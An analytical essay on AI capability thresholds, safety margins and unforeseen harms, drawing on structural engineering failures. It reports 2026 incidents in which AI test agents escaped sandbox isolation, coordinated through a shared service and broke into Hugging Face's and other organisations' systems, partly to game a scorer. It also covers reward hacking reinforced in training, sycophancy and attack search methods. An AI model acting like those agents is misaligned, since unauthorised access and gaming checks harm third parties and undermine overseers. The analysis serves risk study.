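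When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it reported that capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the results arrive. That month, Anthropic also decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

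Anthropic has added the stronger safeguards when it was unclear whether a model needed them. This is a reasonable substitute for a numerical margin, because it doesn't need a unit of measurement and it requires someone to show that the model is safe. It works only for dangers that the assessment covers, since nobody has to show that a model is safe from the others.

AI developers have one advantage over bridge designers, because crossing a capability threshold does not itself cause harm, whereas a rod breaks when its load exceeds its strength. Harm occurs only if someone misuses the model or the model acts harmfully, and safeguards may prevent either. A developer who discovers early enough that a model has crossed the threshold can add safeguards or withdraw the model.

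### Starting from the risk instead

Campos and colleagues propose that developers first set an acceptable level of risk, then derive a capability threshold from it. For example, they might accept a chance of no more than 10 percent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts would then estimate how each step leading to the harm depends on a model's abilities. They might identify the hacking task that a model would have to perform to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large company.

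Each capability threshold would have a minimum standard for safeguards, and a developer that could not meet it would have to stop development until it could. A test result would then have a stated real-world meaning, which is the closest anyone in this debate has come to proposing a strength equation. But the numbers would come from expert judgment, as they did in Ren's model of human error in structural design, and would cover only the steps the experts listed. Aviation regulators can set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours partly because aircraft have flown for so long, and developers have no comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI.

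Raman and colleagues recommend "adequate margins of safety" for uncertainty about both the risk and the safeguards. Such a margin must cover more than Anthropic's old buffer did, because it also allows for safeguards that work less well than expected. They call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but they warn that risk estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. If experts' estimates of the danger level differed by a factor of ten and the doubling time were 4 months, the lowest and highest thresholds would be about 13 months apart. Raman and colleagues would err on the side of safety, which here means choosing a threshold near the bottom of the range.

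Stelling and colleagues also want thresholds to include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. In their study, all twelve developers scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Several of the researchers had helped write the framework by Campos and colleagues on which the study's criteria are based, so developers who reject that approach could dispute the scores. It is easier to check whether a developer's own framework states an acceptable level of risk.

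*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues more broadly that AI developers' emerging safety practices do not fully match established risk management and may even undermine it. Most existing standards for AI risk were written for narrow systems, and risk management normally begins by defining what a system is for and the conditions in which it will operate. A bridge designer can define both before choosing a safety factor, but the developer of a general-purpose model can do so only in part, because users keep finding new tasks for the model and connecting it to new tools.

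## AI harms that were not on the assessment's list

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the attack. Hacking was already on OpenAI's list of dangers, and the test was meant to measure it, but the harm came from the test itself.

In this and similar cases, we can ask what the developer had assessed, what went wrong, and whether a wider margin on the assessed capability would have changed the outcome.

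### The break-in at Hugging Face

The models were working as agents, which are programs that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Their test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can use a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. To measure the models' full ability, it left off the safeguards it puts on released products.

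OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in separate sandboxes began exchanging messages and reached the internet through a service they shared. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories.

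Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that came up in the messages were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

OpenAI says the agents attacked mainly to cheat by looking up solutions online. METR thinks they were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Most agents already had the hidden text, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would reject it because of how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

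METR's explanation of the motives is less certain than its count of the messages. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyze, so they left much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

A wider capability margin would probably not have prevented the break-in. Developers use a margin to decide when to add safeguards, and OpenAI had not extended its strongest safeguards to all of its internal tests. But if OpenAI had required tighter controls for testing any model that might be near a threshold, a wider margin would have triggered those controls sooner. OpenAI now has a similar rule, which requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in tool-using evaluations of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in.

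OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors in its retrospective reviews. If the current system includes those improvements, it may do worse on an incident its builders have not studied.

OpenAI says its sandbox controls addressed risks including unauthorised internet access, so it had foreseen part of the route. The risks it lists do not include cooperation between agents in different sandboxes. METR found that the cooperating agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, so a test of isolated agents would have underestimated the group's capability. A large enough margin could cover that error, but nobody had measured how much ability the other agents would add.

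### Open internet access in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

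Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They actually had access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The Hyatt Regency's engineers and steel fabricator had a similar misunderstanding about who was designing the walkway connections.

The three models involved behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

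- Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the system was real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

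Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. That is reasonable where the model mistook its target for part of the exercise, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real.

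A wider margin on hacking ability would have made little difference, because the models broke in with basic techniques. A margin wide enough to exclude those techniques would probably have covered many earlier models too. Checking the internet connection before the tests began would have taken far less effort and could have prevented all three incidents.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that ran only 1,000 tests would have about a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one such break-in. The risk was less evenly spread than this assumes, since four of the six runs used the same scenario, but a small testing programme could easily have missed the same fault.

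### Training that changes behaviour elsewhere

Some unexpected harms come from a change in how a model tends to behave. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small set of examples.

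Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across test questions, which makes it hard to test for. They also found that a model's internal activity on those questions before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well it would behave on them afterwards. This might let developers find likely problems before they fine-tune a model, but they would still have to think of the right questions.

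Fine-tuning can make a model give worse advice to ordinary users without changing its score on any capability test, so a capability margin would not reveal the change. An assessment made before fine-tuning may therefore not apply afterwards, even if the model has gained no new ability.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. Sycophancy requires no dangerous skill and is not one of the areas that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks for severe harm. The company could therefore have kept a much wider margin in biology or hacking and still released the update.

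Training intended to fix one fault can also worsen another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers first trained models to misbehave, then used different methods to train them to give more consistent answers. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) in 80 percent of runs. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. A developer that checked only for reward hacking could have judged the training a success and missed the increase in sycophancy.

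### Ways to look for unlisted dangers

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave. Testers often start from a known danger, such as help with a weapon, and test whether the safeguards hold. Open-ended red-teaming has no fixed list of dangers. Testers might give a model unfamiliar tools or a very long task, investigate anything odd, and add any new harm pathway they find to the threat model.

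Open-ended red-teaming did not uncover the July incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later, and Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing old transcripts. This is only weak evidence against red-teaming, because a pathway that testers found and closed in time would not have caused an incident. Surveys of collapsed buildings have the same problem, since they leave out errors that somebody caught.

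Incident reviews can reveal pathways that no tester would have imagined, as well as causes, but only after something has happened. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the model that led the attack, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common during one training run. Some attempts had earned rewards, which encouraged more of them. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

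Developers also keep lists of capabilities to watch. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI divides the risks of autonomous AI into several subcategories, including autonomous replication and undermining safeguards. Such a list can help a developer prepare tests before a danger becomes serious, but only if someone has already thought of that danger.

Another method starts from the developer's safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. A defeater is a reason the argument could be wrong even if the evidence for it is true. Suppose a developer argues that a hacking test is safe because the agents have no direct internet access. One defeater is that the agents can use another service that has access. Another is that nobody has checked whether the direct connection is closed.

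Reviewers can also assume that one part of the argument is false without knowing why, much as engineers delete a column from a computer model to see what still stands. For example, they can assume that an agent has left its sandbox and ask what would stop it next. OpenAI's new security design works this way, allowing for the possibility that any single computer or service has been compromised and adding independent barriers around it.

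A search for defeaters helps only if the developer repeats it when conditions change. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had weakened its commitment to do so. In an earlier version of its framework, the company said it would update a safety case through red-teaming and revised threat models. In the next version, it said only that it might update one if monitoring after release showed a need.

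### What the frameworks commit developers to do

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Each criterion had a checklist and a scale from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others reviewed every score. The study includes the reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute individual judgments.

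| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Nine of the twelve developers scored 0 percent on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming might uncover new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for emerging ones. None of them described a process for finding new categories of risk.

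Developers could have made stronger commitments, as OpenAI once had. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI set up a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk and called its existing list "almost certainly not exhaustive". Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 research, but this did not count in the study, which credited only work within a company's framework.

The researchers work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third overall. This is a reason to read the published explanations for G42's scores, although G42 scored no higher than 10 percent on unknown risks.

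Stelling and colleagues say that their criteria resemble some provisions of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but they did not assess compliance with it, so a low score does not mean that a company has broken the Code.

### Whether these harms were foreseeable

After an accident, almost any harm can look foreseeable, because investigators know which warnings mattered. Problems like some of those in the Hugging Face incident had been described in print before it happened. About a decade earlier, OpenAI had published an example of reward hacking in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. A critic could therefore say that the break-in only combined known problems.

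The same was true at Tacoma Narrows, where aircraft engineers already understood flutter but the bridge's designers did not check for it. A published warning protects a system only if somebody turns it into a test or a safeguard. To avoid hindsight bias, a reviewer can compare the harm with the threat model from before the incident. If the model did not include the pathway to that harm, the assessment missed it, even if someone elsewhere had predicted it.

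Some OpenAI staff had seen the pathway before the break-in. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

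OpenAI's blog post says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report published the same day says that they "could have". "Should have" seems fair for the June alert, because the responders had already identified the unusual behaviour. But outsiders cannot tell how many similar alerts had proved harmless, which would affect how reasonable it was to let the run continue.

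### Evidence that open-ended testing works

A study of whether open-ended testing finds new pathways to harm would need to fix and date the threat model before testing began. A list of surprising discoveries would not be enough, because people can decide afterwards that a discovery was surprising. One team would test the listed dangers and another would search freely, with the same model, time and budget. Judges who did not know which team had made each finding would decide whether it was missing from the list. Other researchers would then try to reproduce the harm in a sealed environment.

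The case for open-ended testing would be strong if a team free to search beyond the list repeatedly found more serious, reproducible pathways to harm that were not on it. If most of the team's findings were variations on listed dangers, the developer might do better to spend the money on monitoring or isolation.

Two free teams working separately could also give a rough idea of how much they had missed. If one finds A pathways, the other finds B, and C of these are the same, the estimated total is

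N = A × B / C

Suppose the teams find 12 and 10 pathways, with 4 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. Together they have found 18, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every pathway is equally easy to find. Both teams would probably find the obvious ones, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. The estimate also excludes pathways that neither team could find in its test environment, such as one that appears only when a thousand agents share a service.

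Developers could also check their open-ended testing against later incidents, by keeping dated records of what the testers found and comparing them with the harms that followed. If incidents kept arising through pathways that were not in those records, the testing would be missing important dangers, even if it had found many others.

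## Whether deliberate search makes unforeseen AI harms worse than unforeseen structural failures

Some gusset plates in the I-35W bridge were half as thick as they should have been, yet the bridge stood for 40 years. Nobody spent those years trying different loads to find one that would bring it down. Attackers do try many inputs to find ones that make an AI model fail, and an AI agent pursuing a goal can search for weaknesses in the computers it can reach. How much worse this makes the AI case depends mainly on how much time or money each try takes and what happens after one succeeds.

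### Murphy's computer and Satan's

In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Ross Anderson and Roger Needham explained why it is harder to protect a system from an opponent than from accidents. They studied cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to confirm who they are dealing with. These are hard to get right even though many have only two to five messages, because an opponent who controls the network can alter any message at the worst possible moment. Serious flaws went unnoticed for 12 years in one published protocol and for 17 years in another, which Needham had helped to design.

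One of their cases resembles a strong rod with a forgotten connection. A large British bank put each customer's encrypted PIN on the cash card so that its machines could check PINs offline, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal put someone else's account number on his own card and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. Nobody had broken the encryption, so stronger encryption would not have helped. He also taught other criminals the trick, and the bank eventually had to stop checking PINs offline.

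A protection that works very well against random errors can be useless against a deliberate attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the example of a checksum, a number that the sender calculates from a message so that the receiver can detect damage. A 32-bit checksum misses about one in 4 billion randomly garbled messages. But an attacker who changes the message can also calculate a new checksum to match, so the receiver never detects the change.

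Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) apply the same reasoning to AI in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. A fault that occurs by accident once in a million uses may occur every time if an attacker controls the conditions that trigger it. Security researchers therefore tend to plan for the worst case instead of the average one. But Qi and colleagues point out that a safeguard attackers can bypass may still prevent many accidents.

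The best way to spend money on protection also depends on whether the threat is chance or an opponent. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found that a defender facing chance should spend where the money has the most effect, while a defender facing an opponent should reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site. Suppose a defender has $30 million to protect two sites. A disaster would cause $100 million of damage at site A or $60 million at site B, and each $1 million of protection reduces the damage by $2 million at A or $3 million at B.

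| Damage in $ million | At A | At B | Average if either site is equally likely | If an opponent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan against chance | 80 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Best plan against an opponent | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |

Structures sometimes face opponents as well. The Brooklyn Bridge's wire supplier committed fraud that defeated tests that would have caught accidentally defective wire, but the cables' safety factor happened to cover fraud as well as accidental defects. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, Anderson describes security engineering as building systems that stay dependable "in the face of malice, error or mischance".

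### What ten million tries find

Suppose each try has a chance p of hitting a weakness and the tries are independent. The chance that n tries hit it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

This is the same formula as for a structure that falls if any one of its parts fails. With p at one in a million, it gives:

| Tries | Chance of finding the weakness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
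| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

Ten million tries would take about 27,000 years at one a day, but less than three hours at a thousand a second.

Feedback can greatly shorten the search. A thief who tries the million combinations of a six-digit lock in order needs about 500,000 tries on average. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief needs at most 60. Even with a much vaguer hint, where each try rules out only half of the remaining combinations, 20 tries are enough.

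Whether an attacker's first success makes later ones easier depends on why harmful answers occur once in a million times. A model's answers vary, so the same request might produce a harmful answer at random once in a million tries. An attacker who succeeds with that request is no more likely to succeed the next time. Alternatively, one request in a million might always work while the rest never do. Ordinary users would rarely hit on it, but an attacker who found it could reuse it, share it, and use it against every copy of the same model.

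Real attacks often work only some of the time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if every one of several attempts works, and finds that success rates fall as the number of attempts rises. An attack that works half the time would succeed on all ten attempts in only about one of every 1,000 sets of ten. But an attacker who can try again needs only two attempts on average to succeed once. An attack's unreliability is therefore reassuring mainly when the harm requires an unbroken run of successes.

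### Attackers, agents and training

Outside attackers are the most obvious searchers. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) points out that they can automate many attempts in parallel. It also finds that an attack method that does worse than another on the first attempt can overtake it with more attempts. A developer who tests each method only once may therefore misjudge which is more dangerous.

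Developers typically test with hundreds or thousands of requests, while models in use handle billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict risk at larger scales by estimating how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolating from the ten riskiest. Using 900 requests, they predicted the risk across 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86 percent of their misuse forecasts.

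Developers can use this method to forecast a failure that has never happened. But the requests in these misuse tests did not adapt to the model's answers, so attackers who learn from each attempt could succeed more often than forecast. Somebody must also specify the harmful behaviour in advance, so the method cannot forecast a harm that nobody has listed.

An AI agent can search for weaknesses without anyone wishing to cause harm, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did in the 2026 incidents. Unlike an attacker, such an agent has no reason to look for weaknesses that would not help with its task. But it may keep looking if the task is impossible by the intended route, as many of OpenAI's tasks may have been.

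Training is a search too, because it reinforces any behavior that scores well, whether or not the developer intended it. This is how OpenAI came to reward some of its model's attempts to probe the systems around it. If an unintended solution appears in one attempt in a million and each round of training doubles its odds, it will appear in about half of all attempts after 20 rounds.

A test before training would almost certainly miss this solution. After ten rounds, it appears about once in 1,000 attempts, so a test of 1,000 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of catching it. Optimizing a structure removes strength that no calculation shows to be necessary, but training can also amplify a harmful behaviour that was very rare at the start.

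### Weather and traffic as searchers

Ordinary conditions can also expose a structure's weaknesses, without an opponent searching for them. The welded wartime ships together met enough cold weather and rough seas to reveal that their steel was brittle, and wind exposed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge's weakness within months of its opening.

Random damage can also accumulate, since a crack like the Silver Bridge's never shrinks. But that crack made only one bar more likely to break, while a method of attack that works on one copy of an AI model may work on all of them at once.

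GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* notes that defenders can deceive, deter or distract terrorists, but not a hurricane. Defenders can do the same to criminals who use AI, though the threat of prison is unlikely to deter an AI agent. Zhuang and Bier (2007) warn that general protection against all emergencies ignores how an attacker will respond. For example, an attacker who knows which building has the best locks can choose another.

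### What defenders can find first

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that people can manage AI's risks much as they managed those of earlier technologies. They argue that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems first. Software companies have long used fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers find flaws at a scale no human could match, and although anyone can download them, they have mostly strengthened defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test.

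But the defenders' search has to be thorough. Suppose a program has 50 weaknesses and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each one. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5 percent. If defenders first fix 45 of them, the chance is still 41 percent, and if they fix 49, it is 10 percent. These figures assume the remaining weaknesses are no harder to find than the ones they fixed. If both sides use similar tools, the defenders will already have fixed most of what the attacker would have found, so the chance will be lower.

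A developer's argument that a model is safe has the same problem. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small part of such an argument, made up of seven components. To be 95 percent confident in all seven together, a developer would need to be 99.3 percent confident in each. Barrett and colleagues think this would be very hard to achieve and recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit goal is to find flaws. The remaining 5 percent of doubt matters more when there is an attacker, who will look for the component that is wrong.

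Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect developers to make a model that nobody can misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. Training models to refuse harmful requests has proved "extremely brittle", and they think this brittleness probably cannot be fixed. They would put the main defences outside the model, for example in email filters, secure browsers and the screening of orders for biological materials. These defences resemble structural robustness because they can work without anyone knowing which model an attacker used or how.

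Search is also slower when the harm is physical. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a biological attack still requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. If each try took a week in a laboratory, a million tries, one after another, would take about 19,000 years. This is good evidence that blind trial and error would not work, but a model that gave better advice could greatly reduce the number of tries an attacker needed.

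Developers can slow a search too, as long as the model runs on their own servers. If they allow each account 1,000 requests a day, an attacker needs 10,000 accounts to make ten million tries in a day. If they also close an account after 100 suspicious requests, an attacker whose tries all look suspicious needs 100,000 accounts to make the same number. Developers can also update or withdraw the model within hours, while repairing a bad connection in a bridge may take months.

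### Released weights and slow repairs

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for anyone to download. The owners of the Silver Bridge's sister bridge could demolish it, but a developer can't recall the downloaded copies of a model, and a corrected version doesn't replace them. Anyone with a copy can run it without monitoring or limits on the number of tries, and can look inside it for feedback. *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) concludes that there is no practical way to stop a determined person from turning such models to harmful use.

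The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI's economic effects but not their view of its risks. He argues that AI is unusual because its dangers can emerge without even its developers knowing, and that this would justify letting governments block products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that published models are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions would gain little time unless governments kept extending them. They would rather spend the money on defences that work wherever a threat comes from.

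Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a ban on releasing models would be difficult to maintain, but even a delay of a few months can matter to defenders who are slow to repair their systems. They acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and that tests before a model's release could give defenders more time if governments did them well. They also acknowledge that attackers had a large advantage for a while on the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

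*AI as Normal Technology* also calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. The term refers to an advanced AI system causing a catastrophe by acting against its developer's or user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. Bridge designers had similar grounds for confidence when they lengthened a type of bridge that had worked well at shorter lengths. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also used access that nobody had granted them, so a policy of granting access slowly would not have been enough. But the damage was limited, which fits the view that ordinary security can contain many such failures.

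*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a later reply, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to past technologies. It still reaches some of the same policy conclusions, including that defenders should not slow down their use of AI while attackers speed up theirs. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether defenders' search will keep up than about whether defenders should search.

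### Tries, repairs and harm that lasts

A simple formula shows when it will. Suppose attackers make r tries a day, each with a chance p of success, and defenders repair the weakness after D days. The chance that attackers find it first is

1 − e^(−prD)

Cheap tries increase r, feedback increases p as the search goes on, and fast repair reduces D. Keeping p at one in a million gives:

| Tries a day | Repaired in 1 day | Repaired in 30 days | Repaired in a year |
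|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 26% | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism fits the top left of this table, where each try is expensive or easy to block and defenders quickly find and fix the weakness. The more pessimistic view fits the bottom right. Releasing a model's weights can put it there permanently, because every copy people keep has the same weaknesses. Defenders then have to fix the systems that someone might use the model to attack, and a hospital may take much longer to do that than a software company.

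The formula leaves out how much harm a successful attack would do. If an attack only locks some files and the victim has backups, defenders can recover. RAND (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, in which case the recoverable ones would at least show defenders what to repair. Defenders might not get a second chance after an attack that released a dangerous virus, so even a 1 percent chance of success could be too high.

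In hacking, deliberate search already makes an unforeseen weakness more dangerous than a similar one in a bridge, because attackers can try many times with little effort, they often learn at once whether an attempt worked, and many targets share the same software. The difference is smaller for biological weapons as long as attackers need scarce materials and slow laboratory work. If better models or automated laboratories removed those limits, attackers could search quickly for biological weapons whose harm would be irreversible.
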